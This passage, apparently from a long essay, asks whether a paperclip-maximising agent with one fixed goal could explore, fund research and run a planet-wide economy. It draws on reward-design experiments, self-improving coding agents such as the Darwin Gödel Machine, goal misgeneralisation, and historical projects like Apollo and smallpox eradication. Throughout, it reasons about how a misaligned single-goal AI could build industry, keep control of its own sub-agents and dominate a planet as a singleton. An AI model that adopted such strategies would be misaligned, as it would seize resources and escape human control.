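The results also depend on which differences count as new. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only each robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the correct route could be equally far from the exit, so the program treated them as the same.

A paperclip maximiser's world is more like the maze with missing walls. The maximiser could count the grains of sand on one beach after another and learn something new every time. It would need some idea of which kinds of novelty might matter, and its goal could help with that, just as Lehman and Stanley recorded where the robots finished because they wanted one to reach a particular place.

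### Giving a bounded agent a different reward

Research on reinforcement learning offers another reason to doubt that an agent should aim directly at its goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for asking what reward would make an agent most successful by some outside standard, such as its number of offspring. This is the optimal reward problem. If $F(h)$ is how well the agent's life history $h$ meets that standard, the best reward $r^*$ is

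$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; E\left[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\right]$$

The average is over all the environments the agent might face. Rewarding the agent for exactly what the designer wants is the obvious choice, but may not be the best one if the agent has limited memory or foresight.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

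| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Gets a reward only for eating | 0.09 |
| Gets a reward for eating and for actions it hasn't tried recently | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked and plans accordingly | 1,153 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because its faulty picture of the world kept it in the wrong places. The best reward Sorg and colleagues found gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. With that reward, the bird still couldn't predict where the next worm would be, but it searched the corridors much more systematically.

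In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate limits, but once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, rewarding only eating worked just as well. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unbounded agents never need a separate reward, so this result is no objection to AIXI.

An experiment in Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* is closer to the situation on an empty planet. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small world with two boxes, which contained no food until halfway through its life. The researchers searched through 54,000 possible rewards, and the best one made opening a box less unpleasant than other things the agent could do while hungry. The agent therefore learned to open the boxes before they held any food, and was ready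 when the food appeared. Some other rewards made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat.

One objection to Armstrong's argument is that the best feasible agent for making paperclips might not want only paperclips, and these experiments strengthen that objection. If the maximiser is as limited as the bird, an agent that also enjoys trying new things could make more clips. But the reward that worked best never changed during the agent's life, so the experiments support giving a bounded agent some curiosity but not letting it revise its goals.

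The bird was also too simple to work out that exploring would lead to more worms. An agent that understood its own limits could adopt the rule "try what you haven't tried lately" because it expected the rule to produce more paperclips, and could adjust the rule as it went. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that uses an agent's experience to improve its internal reward during its lifetime.

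### A fixed goal does not require a fixed method

In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley had a fixed goal of getting a robot to the exit. They checked every robot against that goal so that they would know when to stop. When one search method failed, they used another without changing the goal. Their results are strong evidence against judging every step by how close it seems to the goal, but they don't count against having a fixed goal.

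The same researchers later worked on a program that explores in order to get a high score. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes Go-Explore, which plays video games in which a player may have to do many things correctly before earning any points. It saves the places it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. Go-Explore set records on two such games.

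A paperclip maximiser could likewise set aside some laboratories for research with no obvious use. Deciding how many is harder. Calculating the value of information gives the right answer in principle, but it requires the agent to guess how likely an unfamiliar field is to produce anything useful.

Suppose the maximiser expects to make 100 million clips over the rest of its life. An odd research project would use resources that could make 50,000 clips and, if it succeeded, would double the expected total. The project is worth running if its chance of success is above 1 in 2,000. The agent thinks the project's field is equally likely to be promising, with a 1 in 100 chance of success per project, or nearly hopeless, with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The average chance is about 1 in 200, so the agent should start. Each failure makes the hopeless case more likely, and after nearly 300 failures it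 should give up. If the field was promising, the agent would have had about a 95% chance of success by then.

So a fixed-goal agent can start with a guess about how much to explore and then revise it. But the first guess matters a great deal. If the agent had started out thinking the field had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being promising, it would never have run the first project, and nothing would have corrected its mistake.

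A curious agent would have run the project anyway. This is probably the best argument for curiosity as a final goal, since it leads an agent to do research even when it underestimates the value. But the agent would also run many projects that were worthless by any other standard. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) discusses the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for unfamiliar sights may watch a screen of random static forever because every image is new. The maximiser could get much of the same protection against underestimating research by devoting a small, fixed share of its resources to projects it had judged not worth running. It would have a reason to do this if it knew that such judgements had often been wrong.

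### The "Reward is enough" debate

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposes that an agent could acquire every ability we associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. In one example, an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology and even build a corporation.

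The pebble collector would have good reasons to acquire these abilities, just as a paperclip maximiser would, but it may not acquire them by learning from the reward for pebbles. Picking up pebbles on a beach brings a steady reward, while the early steps in founding a corporation bring none. Lehman and Stanley describe this kind of trap, and whether the agent escapes it depends heavily on how it explores.

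Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, think it would be dangerous to build an agent with a single reward, which they compare to the paperclip maximiser. They accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it could produce the full range of human social and linguistic abilities, which involve balancing conflicting aims. For example, someone might want to persuade a friend to do something without damaging the friend's trust.

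Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose a factory has three possible designs, which score as follows for output and safety:

| Design | Output | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

An agent that adds the two scores together, with any fixed weights that sum to 1, will never choose C, even though C may be the only acceptable design. C's weighted total is always 4, while the higher of A's and B's totals is always at least 5.

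This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single number can still represent the preference for C. If the agent multiplies output by safety, C gets 16 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues also mention preferences that no single number can represent, such as always putting safety first and considering output only to break ties. These violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, described earlier. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have such preferences, because it cares about safety only as far as safety affects the number of clips.

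Their other evidence is that animals have many separate drives, which Heylighen also emphasises. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude that no single signal in the brain could handle all these drives. But they allow that an agent with one overall reward might develop several internal ones. To do so, it would have to modify its own structure, so they think it more practical for designers to build in several objectives from the start. That is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with one final goal could create the internal rewards it needed.

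Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation fails to explain even learning and imitation. He traces the hypothesis to behaviourism and to the economist's picture of people as calculating maximisers.

### One score, with and without open-ended search

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known success from pursuing a single objective. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal, and became better than any human player. Even so, during training it added random noise to its choice of moves so that it would try some it would otherwise have ignored.

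AlphaZero shows that a single objective can lead to superhuman skill, but it is weak evidence that one can lead to general intelligence. It learned only board games, and it trained separately for each one. Playing against itself also gave it an opponent of about its own strength at every stage, so it always had a suitable next step in learning, which a paperclip maximiser on an empty planet would have to find for itself. AlphaZero also could not change how it learned. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people designed its learning algorithm, which stayed fixed throughout.

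A more recent system combines one score with open-ended search. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive and used a language model to analyse that agent's failures and suggest an improvement. The agent then wrote the improvement into a copy of its own code. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and kept it in the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

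The chance of choosing a particular agent as a parent was proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks an agent solved and $n$ is the number of working agents it had already produced. An agent that solved half the tasks and had produced four working agents gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved only 30% but had produced none gets 0.12, so the system was slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

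Zhang and colleagues compared this with several simpler versions on two sets of tasks, SWE-bench and a 50-task sample from Polyglot:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps no archive and builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

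The version that always built on the best agent is the fairest test of aiming directly at a score. It finished 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot, but it still roughly doubled the starting scores. Direct search was therefore much more useful here than in the hard maze. The full system's best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

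Some of the full system's advantage on SWE-bench over the version without an archive and the version in which the starting agent wrote every change may come from extra computing, since a full run cost about $22,000 and a run of either of those versions cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, luck is unlikely to explain the full system's lead, because three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

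*Hyperagents* extends the method to tasks other than programming, and lets the agents rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Over five runs, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, while a version without an archive stayed at 0. The starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. The other task was to design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, on which the full system reached 0.372 and the version without an archive reached 0.116.

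The robot task included a trap like the ones in the mazes. After practising with rewards for walking, the agents had to design a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Jumping gets it higher than standing up tall, which is an obvious solution. The hyperagents nearly always found rewards that led to jumping, but a version that used an improvement procedure written by people for the task often got stuck on standing. Both versions kept an archive, so the difference probably came from the hyperagents' freedom to change how they improved themselves.

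Researchers are also looking for better ways to tell which steps that look unpromising are worth keeping. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a coding agent by its whole line of descendants as well as by its own score. A maximiser could similarly judge its laboratories by what later researchers built on their work, but it would still have to wait for that later work to appear.

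In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people set the tasks, the scoring method and the rule for choosing parent agents. The agents changed almost everything else, including their own methods of improvement. This is good evidence that a search can be very flexible while its standard of success stays fixed, but much weaker evidence that such a search could continue for thousands of years. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

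### Training on a score does not make it the agent's goal

None of these systems is clearly a fixed-goal agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score was part of the surrounding program, which used it to decide which agents to copy. The language model inside the agents never changed, so the scores could not have given it a new goal. An agent told to add a tool for viewing part of a file could do the task well without having a high final score as its goal.

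The worm experiment has a similar gap between the designer's goal, which was for the bird to eat worms, and the bird's reward, which was mostly for neglected actions. Vamplew and colleagues point out the same gap between evolution and the animals it produces.

The gap can remain even when training changes the model itself. Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always in the top right-hand corner. The robot might learn to look for the exit or to head for that corner. Either would earn a perfect score in training, so the designer couldn't tell from the score which the robot had learned. If someone then moved the exit, a robot that had learned to head for the corner would still go there instead of to the exit.

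Making the robot more capable wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because it might just get better at reaching the corner. Similarly, a system that learned from a camera's count of paperclips might come to want clips, full storage boxes or, as in Petersen's example, just a good result from the camera. At first, any of these goals could give it a reason to build steelworks.

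## Large projects in human history and the research behind them

No agent with a single fixed goal has ever built an industry to achieve it. The closest human precedent is probably the large project with one stated aim. The Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the campaign to eradicate smallpox all achieved their aims, and each needed technology or organisations that did not exist when it began.

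| Project | Aim | Duration | Cost at the time | Largest workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb, before Germany had one | 1942 to 1945 | About $2 billion | About 130,000 |
| Apollo | A man on the Moon and safely home before 1970 | 1961 to 1969, with landings until 1972 | About $26 billion | About 400,000 |
| Smallpox eradication | No more cases anywhere, within ten years | 1967 to 1977, with checks until 1980 | About $300 million | About 150,000 |

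According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Americans were astounded in August 1945 to learn of the Manhattan Project, a secret operation as large as their car industry. The B-29 bomber cost even more, about $3 billion according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts direct spending on Apollo at $20.6 billion, or $25.8 billion with buildings, operations and the tracking network. The smallpox campaign cost little more than a hundredth of the larger figure, and Healio (2013) reports that only a third of the money was international. Most of the campaign's workers were the affected countries' own health staff.

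### How one aim became thousands of tasks

An atomic bomb needs either uranium rich in a rare isotope, uranium-235, or plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. In 1942 nobody knew how to make enough of either, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army, had his staff try several methods at once. One method used giant electromagnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Copper for the magnets' windings was scarce in wartime, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to use instead. Plutonium required large nuclear reactors, which nobody had built before, and a chemical plant that people could operate from behind thick concrete, because the used fuel was too radioactive to approach.

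Some subgoals appeared only when the work was well under way. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, found that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the simple gun-like bomb they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which crushes a ball of plutonium with explosives from all sides. The new design needed specially shaped charges, and detonators that all fired within about a millionth of a second of each other.

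Apollo's planners decided in 1962 that a small lander would go down to the Moon from a larger craft orbiting it. This saved a lot of weight but required the two spacecraft to find each other and dock, so NASA, the US space agency, practised this in an earlier series of flights, Gemini. It also sent robot probes to find out whether the lunar surface would hold a lander's weight. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* says that NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. The number of contractors' employees on the programme grew much faster, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, so NASA had to learn to manage about ten contractor employees for each of its own.

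The smallpox eradication campaign changed its method but kept the same goal. Epidemiologists first thought they would have to vaccinate almost everyone in the affected regions. *The Global Eradication of Smallpox* describes how health workers in eastern Nigeria, short of staff and equipment, discovered that they could stop the disease by concentrating on the places where it was spreading. This strategy, called surveillance and containment, created new subgoals, such as building a reporting system that detected new cases quickly. The campaign also needed a vaccine that survived tropical heat, and it used a forked needle that made vaccination easier.

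The last subgoal of the smallpox eradication campaign was to check that it had finished. In August 1976 health workers found what looked like the world's last case, a three-year-old girl in the Ethiopian desert. The Lasker Foundation wrote at the time that nearly 150,000 health workers were still searching in other countries, and that she was more likely to be the last case with each passing day. But the disease was still spreading in Somalia. The Center for Global Development's *How do we know* dates the last endemic case to 1977 and the official declaration of eradication to May 1980, after two years of searching. Bostrom's hypothetical agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might recount them forever, but the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped searching once it was sure enough, because it had other work for its staff.

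Few of the people who did this work needed to understand the aim. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of school, sat at control panels and kept needles within set limits. They were enriching uranium, but their supervisors hadn't told them so. Their work served the aim because someone who knew it had chosen the limits. A paperclip maximiser could organise a railway in the same way, with signalmen who didn't know that the railway was there to help make paperclips.

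### Who held the aim

It is hard to say who wanted a man on the Moon for its own sake. In a recorded meeting in 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union, so for him the landing was a subgoal. The scientists on the Apollo programme wanted to do research, while the engineers resented late changes to scientific equipment because these disrupted their plans. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* adds that companies, universities and research centres all competed to advance their fields. Many others presumably just wanted a good job.

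The Manhattan Project also served a further goal, winning the war. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, he left. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some had come to care about the work itself, some wanted to end the war with Japan, and some didn't stop to think about whether to continue.

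An organisation can still have an aim that its members don't share. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group counts as an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them, and that its attitudes need not match those of most of its members. In a version of their argument, three managers must decide whether to launch a rocket, which they should do only if the rocket is ready and the weather is good. The first manager thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks only the rocket is ready, and the third thinks only the weather is good. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the organisation launches, although only one manager would have chosen to.

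On this view, NASA in the 1960s had the goal of reaching the Moon, regardless of what its staff wanted. The WHO's smallpox programme is a more striking case because it never had more than about 150 professional staff, at most six of them at headquarters, yet at times guided as many as 150,000 workers in dozens of countries. A small group with a clear aim can evidently direct a very large number of people who have other concerns.

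None of these organisations kept its aim for long, though. After the first landing, NASA cancelled three of the planned missions and turned to building a reusable shuttle. The WHO moved its smallpox staff to other work. The Manhattan Project's laboratories went on to design better bombs for the Cold War. The foreword to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes the project as the organisational model for later American "big science", so its methods remained in use long after its original purpose had ended. A decade of effort is very weak evidence about whether an agent could want the same thing for a thousand years.

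The projects support the idea that one clear aim can generate a wide range of technical work, including work nobody foresaw, and keep that work coordinated while the plans change. They also give some support to Armstrong's claim that a motivated society could achieve almost any goal. But they don't show whether a mind with no other motives could have done the same. The physicists at Los Alamos brought skills they had acquired out of curiosity, ambition and love of the subject. The projects also drew on an economy that already made steel, trucks and electricity for many other purposes.

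NASA's leaders generally thought that arguments about whose experiment should fly were useful, because competition forced each side to improve its case and led to better plans. Workers who cared only about the Moon wouldn't have had these arguments or needed wages, so someone could still reply that these other motives were mostly a burden. A paperclip maximiser could get the benefit of competition by having two design teams compete, provided that both really tried to win.

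People who devote their lives to one task may resemble an agent with one fixed goal more closely than organisations do. John Harrison, an English carpenter, spent more than forty years trying to make a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude at sea. For his third sea clock, which took nearly two decades, he invented the bimetallic strip, which thermostats still use, and a type of roller bearing that is now common in machinery. He then gave up on large clocks, which had taken half his working life, and solved the problem with an oversized watch. His single aim led him to new inventions and did not stop him from changing his approach.

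But Harrison also wanted the British government's £20,000 prize. He married twice, tuned church bells and fought bitterly for recognition. His obsession was one strong preference among many, and he could rely on other people to grow his food and smelt his brass. He is also famous because he succeeded, while hardly anyone remembers the people who spent their lives trying to build perpetual motion machines.

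### Failures with the same aims

The same problem affects the three projects, because people chose them as examples after they had worked. A fairer test is to look at similar efforts that failed. The Soviet Union also tried to land a person on the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. When the WHO's member states voted for the smallpox campaign in 1966, a campaign to eradicate malaria was in its twelfth year and failing. Many experts argued that eradicating any disease was technically impossible, and according to Healio the smallpox campaign was approved by only two votes.

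The smallpox and malaria campaigns had the same parent organisation and nearly the same aim, so their different results must have had other causes. Much of the difference came from the diseases themselves, which devotion to the goal could not change. Smallpox infects only humans and produces an obvious rash, and one vaccination gives years of protection. Malaria can linger in people who don't feel ill, there was no vaccine, and mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide.

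Large budgets don't guarantee success either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two projects with the energy research that the US government funded after the oil crises of the 1970s, which is generally considered less successful. One likely reason is that a new energy source has to be cheap enough for millions of customers to choose it, whereas NASA was its own customer. A paperclip maximiser that ran its own planet would be more like NASA in this respect.

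The largest collection of evidence on ordinary projects comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how large projects go wrong. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a database of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. In that database:

- 47.9% of projects met their budget.
- 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule.
- 0.5% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the benefits that their promoters had promised.

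Out of 200 typical projects, about 96 stay within budget, 17 of those also finish on time, and one does everything people expected of it.

These figures measure how closely projects match their forecasts, not whether they get built. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost about fifteen times its original budget, but it is still a working opera house. Flyvbjerg also thinks that many promoters deliberately underestimate costs to win approval. An agent with one goal and no one to persuade has no reason to do this, although its divisions might if they had to compete for resources. Honest optimism is harder to avoid, because any planner tends to overlook problems that haven't happened yet.

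The results also vary with the type of project. On average, solar farms exceeded their budgets by 1%, nuclear power stations by 120% and the Olympic Games by 157%. Flyvbjerg's explanation is that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical parts, so its builders get better with practice, while every Olympic host is a beginner. A paperclip maximiser would want to build the same furnace many thousands of times, so it could improve in the same way, though its first furnace might still go badly wrong.

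### What the projects took from earlier research

All three projects began when most of the basic science they needed was already available. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluating Defense Department Research* (1990) describes landing on the Moon within ten years as a goal that was challenging but plausible in 1960, overly ambitious in 1950 and "hare-brained" in 1940. The bomb depended on nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938. They had been firing neutrons at uranium, hoping to make heavier elements, and were baffled to find barium, which is much lighter.

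Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the war, said that the wartime advances were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from earlier basic research (quoted in The New Atlantis, 2020). If he was right, the projects were the last stage of a much longer process, and most of the earlier research was not done with their goals in mind.

In the 1960s the US Defense Department tried to measure how much different kinds of research had contributed to its weapons. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft. For each system, a team of specialists looked for anything new compared with the equipment it replaced and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that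 first tested it. They recorded 710 events, nearly all of them since 1945.

Very few of the 710 events came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge and not to solve an assigned problem. About 61% of the events aimed to meet the needs of a particular system. Only 9% counted as science rather than technology, and undirected science accounted for 0.3% of the total, or about two events.

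The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), and it reached almost the opposite conclusion. The study traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials in early computer memories, and a method of studying molecules by trapping them in frozen gas.

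| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Subjects | 20 military systems | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| What the researchers traced | Improvements on earlier equipment | Everything important that led to the innovation |
| How far back they looked | About 20 years | More than a century in some cases |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
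| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The most common explanation is that Project Hindsight did not look back far enough. TRACES follows magnetic materials from crystal chemistry in 1895 to their first commercial use in the early 1950s. Kostoff (1995) says in *Federal Research Impact Assessment* that undirected research peaks about three decades before an innovation, and that some essential events happen eight or nine decades before it. A study that looks back only 20 years will miss most of this research.

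The numbers in TRACES show roughly how much difference this makes. About 70% of its events were undirected research, 20% were research with a practical purpose and 10% were development. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the undirected events and 38% of the purposeful ones had happened. So out of 100 events, a 20-year limit would keep 21 of the 70 undirected ones and about 12 of the 20 purposeful ones. Even if it kept all 10 development events, undirected research would make up nearly half of the events left. The time limit therefore explains only part of the gap between 70% and 0.3%.

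Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. TRACES classified research by its motive, so work counted as undirected if the researcher was trying to understand something without much regard for its use. Project Hindsight classified research mainly by who organised it, so work that clearly belonged to a larger military programme did not count as undirected. If a physicist studied crystals out of curiosity, on a grant from a navy laboratory that planned to develop better radios, the work could count as undirected in TRACES but directed in Project Hindsight.

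The subjects also differed. Improving a missile mostly requires better versions of existing technology, while building the first electron microscope required the discovery that a magnetic coil can focus electrons much as a glass lens focuses light. Counting events also gives them equal weight. One of the few scientific events in Project Hindsight was the invention of the transistor, which mattered far more to later weapons than most of the other 700 events combined.

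The study's director warned readers not to treat the results as a case against basic science. The final report says the transistor could hardly have come from people who wanted a smaller amplifier but knew nothing about quantum mechanics. It also says engineers constantly use old science they learned at university, such as Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. The study did not count this science as a contribution because it was part of everyone's education.

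Both sponsors had a stake in the answer, and each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results in advance. Both studies also worked backwards from successes. Kostoff's explanation is that sponsors have little interest in examining research that may have gone nowhere.

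Neither study therefore shows which kind of research has more success per project. Suppose a country runs 1,000 undirected projects and 100 directed ones, and 70 undirected and 20 directed projects eventually contribute to an innovation. Undirected research then supplies 78% of the contributions, but only 7% of undirected projects contributed, compared with 20% of directed ones. An agent deciding which kind of research its next laboratory should do would need these success rates, but no one collected them.

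The two studies are reasonably consistent if they describe different timescales. Most improvements over a decade or two come from people who know what problem they are trying to solve, but over half a century or more, the problems they can solve depend on discoveries that someone made for other reasons. Project Retrosight, a later study of 29 research projects on heart disease and stroke, found a similar pattern. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows research policy, it found that clinical research had more effect on society over 15 to 20 years, while basic research had more effect on other research.

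### Paying for research before anyone knows its use

A fixed-goal agent could arguably fund undirected research as a means to its goal, as governments already do. The US Navy helped fund the physicist Charles Townes, whose attempts to amplify microwaves led to the laser. Vannevar Bush argued for basic science on the grounds that it would eventually lead to new technology. The Defense Department continued to support basic research after Project Hindsight, citing national security.

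The agent would have to be patient, as it would for any slow research. If the useful results come 30 years later, an agent that values a paperclip 10% less for each year of waiting would need to get back about 24 paperclips for every one it gives up now for the research to be worthwhile.

Townes himself was curious, even if the Navy officials who funded him weren't, so the maximiser might also need curious minds inside it. That would mean discovery depends on curiosity, but it would do little to limit what the maximiser could build, because a singleton can contain agents with other goals. A researcher who loves physics will work on magnets whether the money comes from a charity or a paperclip company. The maximiser would have to prevent its physicists from taking control of its resources.

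The more serious difficulty is choosing what to fund. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) concludes that nobody can predict all the results of basic research, or all the knowledge that a future innovation will need. Its examples include these:

- Townes's colleagues told him that his work on microwaves was a waste of the university's money. Lasers now carry internet traffic and perform eye surgery.
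- Osamu Shimomura collected huge numbers of jellyfish to find out why they glow. Biologists now use the protein he found to follow individual cells in living animals.
- A faulty furnace at the glass company Corning overheated a sample in 1953, and the result bounced when it hit the floor. The company developed a very strong glass, shelved it in 1971 for lack of customers, and revived it in 2007 for the iPhone.
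- Doctors in the early 1950s tried a new drug on patients with tuberculosis. It didn't cure them, but some became "inappropriately happy", and it became the first antidepressant on the market.

These stories have the same bias as the three great projects, because people rarely write about jellyfish research that led nowhere. The little systematic evidence available also suggests that experts predict poorly. Kostoff reports that reviewers' opinions of research papers correlated fairly weakly with how often other scientists later cited the papers. Reviewers tend to agree about the best and worst proposals but disagree about the many in between. Kostoff knew of no study that had compared reviewers' scores for proposals with the technology that resulted, so he says that confidence in such predictions "rests on faith more than on hard documented evidence".

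Even directed research is hard to predict. In at least three of the systems in Project Hindsight, development began after someone had wrongly given an assurance that all the necessary knowledge was available. About 41% of the research events for one of the three, the Lance missile, happened after development had started, as did 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. Engineers had overestimated what existing methods could do. A maximiser that planned backwards from paperclips would make the same kind of mistake, and would need to keep laboratories ready to supply the missing knowledge.

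However, an agent can gain from research without knowing which projects will succeed. The National Research Council cites an estimate that 10–20% of projects produce 50–80% of the value. Suppose 100 projects each use resources worth a million clips and together bring in 300 million, 80% of it from ten projects. Those ten bring in 24 million clips each, and the other 90 bring in fewer than 700,000 each, which is less than they used. If nobody can tell in advance which ten these are, every project is still worth starting, because the average return is three million clips.

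A large agent has a big advantage here because it can take on many projects. If it picked ten of these projects at random, it would have about a one in three chance of missing every big success. If it picked 50, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. A planet-sized maximiser could therefore rely on averages, as an insurance company does. At first, though, it would have no record of past returns to show that the average is worth having, whereas governments could look back on centuries of science when they decided to fund more of it.

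How an agent treats failure also matters. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding research in the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds scientists instead of specific projects, for five years at a time. It tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health are usually shorter, fund a project the scientist has described in advance, and are harder to renew if the project goes badly.

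The economists compared the institute's scientists with others who had similar records and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also produced more flops, as one would expect from people who take more risks.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so its statistical comparison may not fully correct for the institute's generous funding or its practice of picking people it expects to do unusual work. Citations also measure influence on other scientists, which may never lead to better technology. Still, the results suggest that a funder can get more discoveries by reviewing researchers less often and tolerating more failure. An agent that wanted only paperclips could adopt this policy as easily as a charity could.

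A maximiser might find it harder to have enough different opinions about which research to fund. Project Hindsight found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts. Typically, a researcher's colleagues knew about the work and thought the approach was wrong, so the researcher left and found funding elsewhere. The final report recommends keeping several sources of funding for every field. If one reviewer rejects a good but strange idea 80% of the time, five reviewers who judge independently and have their own budgets will all reject it only 33% of the time. Five copies of one reviewer, with the same information, would all make the same mistake, so an agent that ran its research with copies of itself would have to make them disagree.

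## Directing a planet-wide economy towards one goal

NASA could order steel, trucks and electricity from an economy that already made them for other customers. A paperclip maximiser that ran a whole planet would have no outside suppliers. It would have to decide how much steel to put into rails, furnaces, pumps and paperclips. These decisions depend on each other because mines need pumps, pumps need electricity, and power stations may need coal from the same mines.

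A project also ends, so Apollo's managers could ask people to work exhausting hours for a few years until the landing. An economy with no end date has to keep training new workers, replacing worn-out machines and handing control to successors that still want paperclips. Much of the information needed to run it is known only to whoever is on the spot, such as the worker next to a pump that is about to fail.

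### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek built his case against central planning around this kind of local knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) begins with an imaginary planner who knows every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. This planner can find the best plan by logic alone. It should move resources around until a little more of any resource would be worth the same in every use, which is essentially Omohundro's resource balance principle.

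Hayek objects that nobody ever has all this information. One person knows of an idle machine, another knows of a ship that will sail half empty, and a third knows that a supplier is about to miss its deliveries. These facts change daily. Officials can't collect them as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may be what matters. Hayek concludes that a planner has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

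The man on the spot has the opposite problem, because he doesn't know what is happening elsewhere. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it without needing to know why it has become scarce. An economy with a million kinds of goods has about half a trillion pairs of goods that someone might have to weigh against each other, but a million prices are enough to compare them all.

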